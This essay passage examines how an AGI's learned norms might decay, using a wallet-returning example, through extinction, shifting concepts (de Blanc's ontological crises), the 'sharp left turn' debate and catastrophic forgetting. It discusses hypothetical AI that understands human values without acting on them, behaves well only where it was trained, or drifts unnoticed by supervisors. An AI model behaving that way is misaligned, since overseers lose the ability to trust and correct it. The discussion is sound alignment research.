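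Byrnes illustrates the result with an all-powerful being called Omega, who offers him a series of secret bargains. In the first, he can prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV by putting an annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. The bargains get worse until Omega offers his spouse a small bubble tea in return for destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would know, because just thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An AGI whose rewards depended only on outward events would have no such feeling to stop it, and each secret bargain that brought it reward would teach it to accept the next.

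This is a hypothesis about human brains, and the bargains are imaginary. If the hypothesis is right, it also limits how long the norm lasts, because the learned model still updates when people are present. A machine that worked among people who didn't care about lost wallets would come to expect less approval for returning them. Once the imagined approval was worth less than 0.2, it would no longer outweigh the disadvantage of returning a wallet, and the norm would fade as before.

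A similar mechanism could explain why phobias last. Byrnes calls a learned expectation that prevents its own correction a "trapped prior", a term he borrows from the writer Scott Alexander. If just thinking of a spider causes strong arousal, and the steering part of the brain uses that arousal as the correct answer, the learned part gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless. In the update rule, r then equals V, so nothing changes. Byrnes says that such a fear may survive thousands of encounters and may require carefully designed exposure therapy. A horror of stealing could in principle be trapped in the same way, but he presents phobias as an exception, and nobody has shown that ordinary moral norms work like them.

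### Can early habits choose later rewards?

In a comment on Byrnes's post on heritability, a reader raised a different objection. The range of possible experiences is so large, the reader wrote, that a person who starts in one part of it may not reach another in a lifetime. Parents influence where the child starts. Someone who never tries living dishonestly never gets the rewards of it and so can't be changed by them, just as the machine that never kept a wallet never got the reward for keeping one.

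Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how early habits might lead to rewards that strengthen them, as well as limiting exploration. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. In an example from *Shard Theory*, an overview of the idea, a baby reaches towards a bright red disc, which is a lollipop, and gets it into her mouth. The pleasure strengthens whatever in her brain led her to reach. The next time she sees a red lollipop, she is more likely to reach for it and get another reward, which strengthens the habit again.

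*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example. A woman tells a joke, her friend smiles, and the smile rewards the thoughts that led to the joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, the resulting "friendship-shard" inclines her to spend time with him. By extension, an honest person might look for honest friends and for work where people appreciate honesty. She would then receive rewards that kept her honest, partly because she was already honest.

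In the wallet example, if a praised return is worth 1 and an unpraised one −0.2, the average reward stays above zero as long as people praise more than one return in six. A machine that could choose to work where that happened could keep the norm for a long time. Where nobody praised returns, though, the habit would weaken with each one, since shards also grow and shrink through reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward often "chisels cognitive grooves" into an agent rather than becoming what the agent wants. Byrnes partly agrees. He avoids saying that people maximise their future reward, because he thinks the brain favours whichever thought is appealing now. On either view, someone can refuse a drug that would give her enormous pleasure, and a machine can leave a ban untested even when breaking it would bring more reward.

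The main disagreement is over how many ways of living people end up trying. Byrnes thinks moving, working and falling in love expose them to enough alternatives for their innate rewards to prevail in the end. His critics think early habits influence which alternatives they meet. Both probably happen, and we can't tell from either argument which has the greater effect on a norm such as honesty. An AGI would have little chance to choose congenial company if its owners assigned it to one job after another. But if it could plan its own career, it could choose such company more systematically than any person.

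### When an old lesson comes back

In animals, the decline of a learned response is not simple unlearning, although the example has so far treated the decline of a norm that way. When an expected outcome repeatedly fails to arrive and the learned response dies away, psychologists call this *extinction*. According to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), the main weakness of the Rescorla–Wagner model is that it predicts extinction will erase the original learning, which researchers widely agree it does not.

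An extinguished response can come back in several ways. It sometimes returns after time alone, which researchers call spontaneous recovery. It can also return after the animal encounters the original outcome, such as a shock, without the cue, or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response. The psychologist Mark Bouton explained such findings by proposing that extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first.

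*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) describes the usual test of renewal, the return of an extinguished response after a change of setting. An animal learns a response in one setting, A. Researchers extinguish the response in another setting, B, then return the animal to A, where the response reappears. They have observed renewal in humans, rodents and pigeons, with both rewards and punishments, so it is not limited to fear.

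A machine that worked this way might learn to return wallets in the town where its engineers trained it, then stop in a city where nobody thanked it. It would keep the original value of 1 but learn a separate value of −1.2 that applied only in the city. The total there would be −0.2, so it would leave wallets on the ground, and someone watching only in the city could not tell whether it had forgotten the norm. Back in the training town, the separate value would no longer apply, and the machine would start returning wallets again.

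This suggests that the update rule needs additions. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) proposes that an animal learns to associate safety with the place where extinction happened, and that the fear can return because this association fades over time. The model also predicts that waiting should bring back less fear if researchers test the animal somewhere other than where extinction happened. Its authors knew of no experiment that had tested this.

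The simple rule also wrongly predicts that a learned value fades sooner when the rewards were irregular. If people had praised only half of the machine's returns during training, the value would have settled at around 0.4. Once the praise ended, it would have fallen below zero after about 22 returns instead of 35. Animals tend to show the opposite pattern. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* (2013) reports that fear fades faster when every cue has led to a shock than when only some have. One likely reason is that an animal used to irregular shocks takes longer to notice that they have stopped. If norms are similar, a child whose parents praised her honesty only now and then might stay honest longer after the praise stops than one praised every time.

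Some procedures may weaken an old memory more permanently. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* (2020) distinguishes extinction from reconsolidation, in which a brief reminder reactivates the original memory and may leave it open to change. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020), researchers taught mice to fear a sound and waited thirty days. They put some of the mice in an unfamiliar open arena for five minutes, two hours before a session that combined a reminder with extinction. In these mice, the fear did not return with time, a change of place or another shock. The groups had only nine or ten animals each, and a mouse's fear of a sound is very different from a person's honesty, but the result suggests that outcomes other than suppression are possible.

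An AGI might not share this feature of animal memory. It might if its designers copied the brain's learning methods closely, but a simpler design could erase values, as the update rule does. If the AGI suppressed values instead of erasing them, engineers might be able to revive a norm that had gone unrewarded. But a bad habit that the machine seemed to have unlearned could also return, which would weaken Byrnes's claim that continual learning corrects misgeneralized goals. Engineers who retrained a machine that had begun to keep wallets would need to test it again in the place where it picked up the habit, because its good behaviour in the laboratory might not last once it left.

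## What happens to a norm when the concepts it relies on change?

A machine could keep getting the same reward for returning lost wallets and still stop returning some of them, because it no longer considers them lost or owned by anyone. The rule relies on concepts such as "lost" and "owner", and a machine that keeps learning will revise them. It might split "owner" into the person who dropped the wallet, the bank that issued the cards and the insurer that has already paid for the loss. It might merge "lost" with "abandoned" after finding that people rarely come back for either kind of thing. If it became good enough at predicting what people do with objects, it might stop using the concept of ownership.

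Peter de Blanc named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the part of an agent's world model that specifies what exists. An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent's goals use concepts that its improved world model no longer contains. De Blanc's example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not include them. The agent then can't tell which situations would meet its goal.

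Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about what happens in the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. A brain-like AGI would partly avoid the problem in this way, since its reward function would keep working however its concepts changed. But a reward function that contains nothing about wallets can't determine what "owner" should mean after the change.

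### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

De Blanc considers an agent that has switched from an old model of the world to a new one. Its programmers gave every state in the old model a utility, a number for how desirable that state is, but the states in the new model have no utilities yet.

Both models have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a table T<sup>x</sup> gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The possible actions and observations are the same in both models.

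A map, φ, connects the two. For each state of the new model, φ gives a probability for every state of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

U<sub>new</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>o</sub> φ(o | s) × U<sub>old</sub>(o)

The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical, the map should be nearly one-to-one. He therefore adds a second map, φ<sup>−1</sup>, which runs from the old model to the new one and need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent can use either model to make predictions for the other. For example, it can translate a state in the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. This should match what the new model predicts directly,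 and the two models should also predict similar observations.

To measure the mismatch, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He chooses the maps that minimise the total:

Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φ<sup>−1</sup>T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ) + D(A<sub>1</sub> ‖ A<sub>0</sub>φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φT<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>φ<sup>−1</sup>) + D(A<sub>0</sub> ‖ A<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup>)

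Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The two terms with A follow de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula has an extra map in each, which would keep the tables from fitting together.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random mappings between the old and new places and improved them step by step, and he kept the best result of ten runs. Four of the five places matched an old place almost perfectly. The middle one matched the old second place with probability 0.503 and the old third place with probability 0.496. The right end kept its utility of 1 and the other places stayed at 0, which is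 what most people would expect.

The example is easy because the goal concerns a place that hardly changed. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the new middle place a utility of 0.503, although nobody decided that standing there was half as good. De Blanc also reports that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That holds for the ends, but the new middle place, translated to the old model and back, returns to the middle only 28 per cent of the time.

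De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method doesn't yet cover agents that get new sensors, models that divide time differently, or quantities that vary continuously. He hopes others will find better solutions, and suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### When something is 70 per cent owned

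Suppose a machine's early world model sorts everything into owned and ownerless. Taking something has a value of −10 if it is owned and 0 if it is ownerless. The machine then finds a digital account that a trading program opened and filled with its own earnings, before the company that ran the program closed down. The early model had no place for property that software had earned. If φ matches the account to "owned" with probability 0.7 and to "ownerless" with probability 0.3, the value of emptying it is

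0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7

These invented figures show how averaging can weaken a norm. If the money is worth 8 to the machine, emptying the account has a total value of +1, so the machine would do it. It would leave the same sum in an ordinary wallet, because taking it from there has a total value of −2.

A careful person who was 70 per cent sure that something had an owner would try to find out. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 1 and gives a definite answer. The machine would learn that the account is ownerless three times in ten and could then take the 8, so asking first is worth 0.3 × 8 − 1 = 1.4, which is better than emptying the account at once. But asking helps only if there is a fact to discover. The middle place in the corridor was a new place that resembled both the old second place and the old third, and the figure of 0.503 did not mean that it was really one or the other.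 The trading program's account may be like that. If so, searching the records will not show whether it is "really" owned, and someone has to decide how the rule should apply.

An average also can't fall outside the range of the old values. If a thousand pensioners turned out to depend on the account, the AI's teachers might want emptying the account to count as −500, but no average of −10 and 0 can be lower than −10.

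De Blanc's criterion can also match the wrong states, because it depends only on what the models predict. If owned and ownerless wallets look the same to the machine and behave the same way when it picks them up, pairing the old "owned" with the new "ownerless" fits as well as the correct pairing, even if ownership was the distinction that mattered most to the teachers.

Small losses could accumulate too. If the machine revised its concepts three times, and each time translated only the previous version's values, again with a weight of 0.7, −10 would become −7, −4.9 and finally −3.4. A machine that could gain 4 by taking something would still leave it alone after two revisions but take it after three. De Blanc's own proposal avoids this by having programmers, before they turn the agent on, translate the original goal directly into every model it might adopt. They would need to know the possible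 models in advance, but a brain-like AGI would make up its own.

Such a machine might also have no complete utility function to translate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function, because many mechanisms throughout the body each do part of its job. A brain-like AGI would likewise have no stored number for every state of the world, because its value function would score thoughts as they came up. When the machine first thought about the trading program's account, the value function would presumably generalise from similar thoughts about wallets and abandoned furniture. That might produce something like de Blanc's average without anyone having chosen it.

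### New ideas bring new choices

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its goals refer to coins and its new model contains only particles.

A brain-like AGI's concepts would change without outside interference. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes describes scientific progress as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build new ideas on top of those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense and their judgement improves with practice. A machine that ran the same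 loop could go far beyond what its teachers knew.

*Distribution shift* is AI researchers' term for a difference between the situations a system learned from and the ones it now faces. Usually something outside the system causes the shift, as when the climate changes and an animal's habits no longer suit its environment, but a machine that runs Byrnes's loop would cause the shift itself. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that outside observers might not see this happen, since the change is in how the machine thinks about its surroundings and which plans occur to it.

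New plans can cause trouble even when the concepts stay the same. A machine whose idea of ownership has not changed might invent a way to find lost wallets before their owners notice they are missing, then charge a fee to return them. Every wallet would go back to the right person, but the machine's teachers would never have said whether this was acceptable because none of them had thought of it.

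Byrnes illustrates the problem with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to pass on as many genes as possible. She could not make them want that directly, so she gave them hunger, pain, a taste for sweetness and other drives that worked well in Africa at the time. When she came back in 2025, she found people drinking cola, exploring video games instead of the landscape, and taking drugs to change the appetites she gave them. Her drives still operated, but people had invented choices she had never considered.

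Ev might also find that her own goal was unclear. Byrnes asks how she would feel if people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that protected them from cancer. She might be delighted if she wanted them to pass on genetic material of any kind, or appalled if she wanted DNA in particular. Nothing she did 100,000 years ago shows which she wanted. The teachers of the wallet rule could be in the same position with the trading program's account, since they may never have formed a view about property that belongs to software.

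### The "sharp left turn" dispute

Byrnes's story is part of a longer argument about what happens to an AI's values when its abilities grow quickly. Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalise better than alignment. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose skills extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behaviour will fail at the same moment. People call this sudden change the "sharp left turn".

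Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the difference by arguing that the world corrects false beliefs, because plans that depend on them fail, but doesn't correct values in the same way. An AI that is wrong about the strength of steel will build a bridge that collapses, but if it concludes that owners no longer matter, its predictions can be as accurate as before. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions in training, and that this helps clever behaviour extend to new situations more than it helps behaviour that fits human values. On this view, an AI could understand what its supervisors want and still not value it.

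Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He thinks that judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. In today's AI systems, the part that learns to score outputs as good or bad is often a small addition to a large language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what scoring requires. People also write about their values constantly, so an AI trained on their writing has plenty to learn from. Byrnes illustrates the idea by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is already against making one.

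Millidge also suggests that a cautious AI could treat anything it was unsure about as bad. That would mean using −10 instead of −7 for the trading program's account, and the AI would leave the money alone. The same caution could make it useless in unfamiliar work, where almost everything is uncertain, but Millidge thinks that is a sensible trade-off when the risk is an AGI with the wrong values. He also warns that an AI that searches hard for high scores may find mistakes in whatever does the scoring, and he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by reward.

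The two sides of this disagreement are largely discussing different abilities. Millidge makes a good case that an AI will *understand* human values as it grows more capable. Soares and Yudkowsky need not deny this, but they doubt that it will keep *acting* on them. The gap between understanding and acting could be especially wide for a brain-like AGI, since on Byrnes's account it would not pick up values by reading. There is also a little evidence from language models that teaching values can have shallow effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training one model on either "aligned" or "misaligned" documents made a difference in tests close to the training material, but had little effect in more realistic ones.

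The pessimists' main historical example is evolution, which shaped our ancestors to leave descendants, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. Quintin Pope, who helped to propose shard theory, objects that this tells us almost nothing about AI. By his estimate, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, so progress suddenly sped up when human culture began to pass some of that learning on. AI developers already keep much of what their systems learn, so they can't get the same speed-up by starting to keep it. Pope also argues that each of us learns from birth in a world that already has ice cream and contraception. We are not ancient people in a new setting, so our tastes are not an old goal that failed to generalise.

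Byrnes accepts that evolution is a poor analogy, so he replaced it with Ev, an imagined designer. She writes people's reward function once and lets them learn, as he expects AGI programmers to do, instead of selecting people over thousands of generations. He thinks Pope explains well how people pass ideas on but neglects how they select and accumulate them. Other critics, including Katja Grace, answer that Ev should be fairly pleased, since humanity has not died out and most people still want children. Whether she would be pleased depends on what she wanted, which Byrnes says one can make up. He concludes only that she would be surprised, and that programmers might be too.

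The programmers would have advantages over Ev, who was absent for 100,000 years. They could test the machine, inspect its internals, and watch it as it ran. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a difference, but expects companies to want machines that work without it. He leans pessimistic but admits that no historical case resembles an AGI whose makers had deliberately fixed a learned concept as its goal.

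### Teaching the concept again

If people were still involved whenever the machine revised its concepts, they could tell it how the old rule applied. An engineer might show it twenty accounts of different kinds and mark the ones it should leave alone. A few examples might be enough. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, infer that a baby must have picked out nearly all the likely meanings before hearing the word. A machine that already distinguished between kinds of property would need only enough examples to show which distinction its teachers meant.

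A few examples can still fit more than one rule. Researchers at Anthropic trained two language models on documents that gave different reasons for preferring certain cheeses, affordability for one model and support for America for the other (Alignment Science Blog, 2026). They then trained both on identical examples of cheese preferences. Each model extended the examples to new cases according to the reason it had learned earlier. A machine that had come to think of ownership in terms of who would complain might likewise take the engineer's twenty answers as a list of accounts whose owners would complain.

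The engineer also has to understand the new concepts. Byrnes doubts that people could rely on a weaker, trusted AI for this. If a machine's motives shifted because it had learned new ways of thinking, the supervising AI would have to learn them too, and its own motives might shift. Checking one decision in a thousand would not be enough either, because after the machine had spent six months building up a company, each of its decisions would depend on knowledge that the supervisor lacked.

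Even with perfect labels, a brain-like AGI would learn only which things people call owned, and its value function would not change unless rewards came with the labels. A machine with Approval Reward might need less help, because it could imagine how its teachers would react if it emptied the account, but it would still be guessing their opinion of something they had never considered.

### Why physics doesn't end friendships

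People still care about their friends after learning that their friends are made of atoms. A reader of Wei Dai's post made the same point about food, saying that knowing apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat one. So a better account of the world does not have to destroy the concepts that values depend on.

Wei Dai explains this by the way people store what they learn. In everyday life we divide the world into ourselves, other people and things. When we learn physics, we keep that picture rather than rebuilding it out of particles. We leave our values attached to it and consult physics only for certain purposes, such as working out whether a bridge will hold. So we can feel sorry for a friend in pain without first deciding exactly which movements of particles make up her pain. A brain-like AGI might do the same, since it would have practical reasons to keep the idea of a person,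 such as predicting where a crowd will go, which would be hopeless to work out from the positions of atoms.

On this view, a norm is safest when new knowledge only explains what its concepts are made of. Another commenter on the post thought that learning something isn't real at all would be much harder to cope with. Ownership therefore looks fairly secure. A machine might learn that ownership is only a convention, which people enforce through courts and disapproval, but conventions exist and affect what people do. A rule against taking offerings left for a ghost would be in more danger, because the machine might learn that ghosts don't exist. Even then the damage can be limited. Wei Dai considers losing belief in God a mild case because the rest of the picture, including oneself, other people and things, stays the same.

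He doubts that the human method would keep working everywhere. It may fail if people come to have many copies of themselves or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. If a thousand copies of one woman remember dropping the same wallet, the finder can't work out whose it is by learning more physics. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers usually pick cases where people would mostly agree on the right answer. The survival of friendship is one of those cases, so it may make the general problem look easier than it is.

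People also have several reasons for most of what they value. Someone who became confused about ownership might still return a wallet because she felt sorry for whoever had lost it. A machine that had learned the rule from one narrow definition of "owner" would have no other reason to return it. Gradual change also carries a danger that the robot's crash does not, because everyone notices a crash. The LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Ontological crisis* warns that changes in an AGI's concepts could go undetected until something went wrong.

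### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The problem would be smaller if any capable learner ended up with roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, but explain them with different hidden concepts. If one agent's concept, Λ, meets two conditions, that agent can be sure that the other's concepts contain the information in Λ. The first condition, *mediation*, is that once Λ is known, learning X<sub>1</sub> doesn't help predict X<sub>2</sub> any further. The second, *redundancy*, is that Λ can be worked out from either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> alone.

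Temperature passes both tests, at least approximately. Two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed container give the same temperature reading, and beyond that, you can learn almost nothing about the details of one region from the details of the other. Any other concept that fully explains the connection between the two regions must therefore include the information about temperature. The agent in de Blanc's first example could expect to recover its goal after moving to quantum physics if it had stated the goal in terms of temperature instead of atoms, as long as the new theory made the same predictions about the gas.

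The proof allows for small errors, but without further assumptions no other kind of concept has such a guarantee. Ownership of an ordinary wallet might roughly qualify, because the name on a bank card and a worried phone call to the police would each identify the same person. There is no such agreement between clues for the trading program's account. The guarantee also requires both agents to make the same predictions, and a machine's predictions would differ from its teachers' wherever it had learned more than they had.

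Experiments also provide evidence of convergence, though researchers disagree about how much it shows. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even if one learned from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can look more similar because of how researchers measure similarity. Most of the trend in overall similarity disappeared after they corrected for this, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Larger networks still agreed more on which items are close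 neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

By analogy, two machines might agree that a lost wallet is most like a lost phone or a mislaid bag but disagree about how close any of them is to abandoned furniture. That would be enough to apply the wallet rule to phones, but perhaps not to decide about the trading program's account. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the way Gröger and colleagues applied the correction could have removed a real trend, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the separate possibility that some of the apparent agreement comes from chance correlations and not from a shared grasp of reality.

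These studies compare separate networks, but the wallet rule depends on whether one machine's concepts stay recognisable over years of learning. Even if they do, the machine might know who owns a wallet and, like a thief, not care.

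## Could new learning overwrite old norms by accident?

A machine could lose its rule about returning wallets even if its rewards and concepts stayed the same. Suppose it spends a month learning tax law. People still thank it for returning wallets, and its concept of an owner hasn't changed. But the network that stores its values also stores some of what it learns about tax, and each lesson changes some of the same connections. By the end of the month, the machine may no longer care whether wallets get back to their owners.

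Overwriting old norms by accident would be a case of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new. Researchers have known about the problem since the late 1980s, and it remains a major obstacle to continual learning. Language models can lose some of their safety training when companies train them further, though forgetting is only one possible reason.

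### How one lesson damages another

A network stores all its lessons in the same set of weights, and many weights affect more than one output. For example, an imaginary network might have only three weights, a, b and c. Its value for returning a wallet is a + b, and its answer to a tax question is b + c. After its moral training, a and b are both 0.5 and c is 0, so returning a wallet has a value of 1.

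The right answer to the tax question is −1, but the network gives 0.5. Training lowers b and c by the same amount, because they affect the answer equally, and stops when b is −0.25 and c is −0.75. The tax answer is now correct, but the value of returning a wallet has fallen to 0.25, and another lesson like this one would take it below zero.

The network could have learned the right tax answer and kept the wallet rule at its full value if b had stayed at 0.5 and c had fallen to −1.5. But the tax lessons included no wallets, so damage to the wallet rule did not add to the training error. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that weights that solve a new task are not guaranteed to solve an old one.

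Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated the problem with pictures of handwritten digits. For each new task, they scrambled the pixels of all the pictures in the same new way, so the network had to learn to read the digits again. When training moved to the second task, errors on the first rose steeply. In another experiment, an agent that practised ten Atari video games in turn never learned to play more than one of them.

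People experience some interference too. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught people and networks one task, then another, then retested them on the first. When the tasks were similar, both people and networks benefited more from prior knowledge on the second task but did worse when they returned to the first. People the researchers call "lumpers" carried over more to the second task than others did and also had more interference.

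If norms work like these tasks, learning tax law may be less likely to change the wallet rule than learning something similar to it. For example, a machine that took a job clearing out empty houses would learn to throw away most of what it found. It could learn this faster by reusing what it knew about lost property, but that might also change how it treated wallets.

### Holding the important weights in place

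Engineers could prevent forgetting by freezing the network's weights, but then the network couldn't learn anything new, such as tax law. *Stability* is the ability to keep old learning, and *plasticity* is the ability to learn new things. Improving one often harms the other, which researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues held every weight near its old value with equal force, their network forgot much less of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly.

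Their solution, *elastic weight consolidation*, holds some weights more firmly than others. While the network learns the new task, it minimises

L(θ) = L<sub>new</sub>(θ) + Σ<sub>i</sub> (λ/2) F<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sup>∗</sup><sub>i</sub>)²

Here L<sub>new</sub> is the error on the new task, θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, and θ<sup>∗</sup><sub>i</sub> is the value that weight had after the old task. F<sub>i</sub> estimates how sharply errors on the old task would increase if the weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value and is stiffest for the weights that matter most to the old task.

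Suppose a single weight was best at 1 for the old task and would be best at 0 for the new one, with L<sub>new</sub> = θ²/2. The network then minimises

θ²/2 + (λF/2)(θ − 1)²

This is lowest where its slope, θ + λF(θ − 1), equals zero, so

θ = λF / (1 + λF)

If the weight matters a lot to the old task and λF is 4, the weight settles at 0.8, close to its old value of 1. If λF is 0.25, it settles at 0.2. Either way, the weight is a compromise between the 1 that suits the old task and the 0 that suits the new one.

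A network with more weights can sometimes avoid the compromise. In the three-weight example, the wallet rule doesn't use c, so c has no spring. Elastic weight consolidation would leave b at 0.5 and lower c to −1.5, and the machine would learn its tax law without weakening the wallet rule. In the Atari experiment, the method let a single agent learn several games.

Animal brains may protect important connections in a similar way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite studies in which some of the tiny spines that connect neurons grew larger when mice learned a new skill. The spines stayed larger while the mice learned other tasks, and the mice could still perform the skill months later. When researchers erased those spines, the mice lost the skill.

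To use this method on norms, engineers would have to decide when a norm had been learned well enough to protect. The Atari agent began protecting what it had learned about a game only after 20 million frames of play, but moral education has no obvious point at which a lesson is complete. The method would also protect a mistaken lesson as firmly as a good one.

### Replaying old lessons

Another way to prevent forgetting is to mix old examples with new ones, which researchers call *replay*. If every ten tax questions came with one wallet example, training would correct any damage to the wallet rule. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that a system with many tasks would need to store too many examples. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, still lists storage as a drawback, along with the privacy risks of keeping old data.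 Designers can instead give each new task its own module and freeze the rest of the network. This prevents most forgetting, but old knowledge then helps less with new tasks.

The brain seems to use replay as well. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the hippocampus and cortex learn at different speeds. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and later reactivates it in the cortex, where connections change a little each time. Because the cortex learns gradually and from a mixture of memories, it can add new knowledge without overwriting the old. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares older ones.

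Later research has complicated this account. According to *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, memories also become more stable through processes within single cells and brain regions. Some evidence supports replay in people. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 25 people learning a sequence of movements. More frequent replay during rest accompanied larger early improvements, though this doesn't show that the replay caused them.

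Simulations can test the cause more directly. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers trained a simulated brain network on one task and then another. Its accuracy on the first task fell to 52 per cent, no better than chance. The network could do both tasks if the researchers mixed them during training or gave it periods of simulated sleep.

AI developers have borrowed the idea. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told the trade magazine R&D World that some of the company's game-playing networks had a memory buffer "akin to the hippocampus". The buffer stored recent play and replayed it in mixed order, so that no single stretch of play dominated learning.

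A brain-like AGI might have something similar, since Byrnes includes the hippocampus in the part of the brain that learns. How well this protected the wallet rule would depend on what the machine replayed. If it replayed mostly recent events, then after a month of studying tax law it would replay mostly tax law. A machine with Approval Reward might also rehearse the rule whenever it imagined its teachers' reactions.

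### Learning from one's own attempts

Recent experiments suggest that how much a system forgets depends on how it learns. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching an existing model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers, and rewards strengthen the successful ones. The experiments covered a language model learning mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model learning to pick up a can. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new tasks, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the models could already do.

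Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so the model's behaviour tends to stay close to what it was. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far training changed the model's answers on the new task. This measure accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

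When supervised training used correct answers that required as little change as possible, the image-recognition network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that old skills survived because behaviour changed little, not because the training used rewards.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to learning from demonstrations. They used one language model as both teacher and student. The teacher saw a worked example, while the student made its own attempt and learned to match the answers the teacher would favour. The model learned to use tools, then to answer science questions, then medical ones, and kept its earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill once training moved to the next.

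This is encouraging for a brain-like AGI, whose value function would learn largely from its own attempts. But its world model would learn by predicting events, which is closer to learning from supplied answers. The experiments also tested skills rather than motives, and they relied on average scores, which can stay high even when a model loses a rule that matters in one case in ten thousand.

### When a network stops learning

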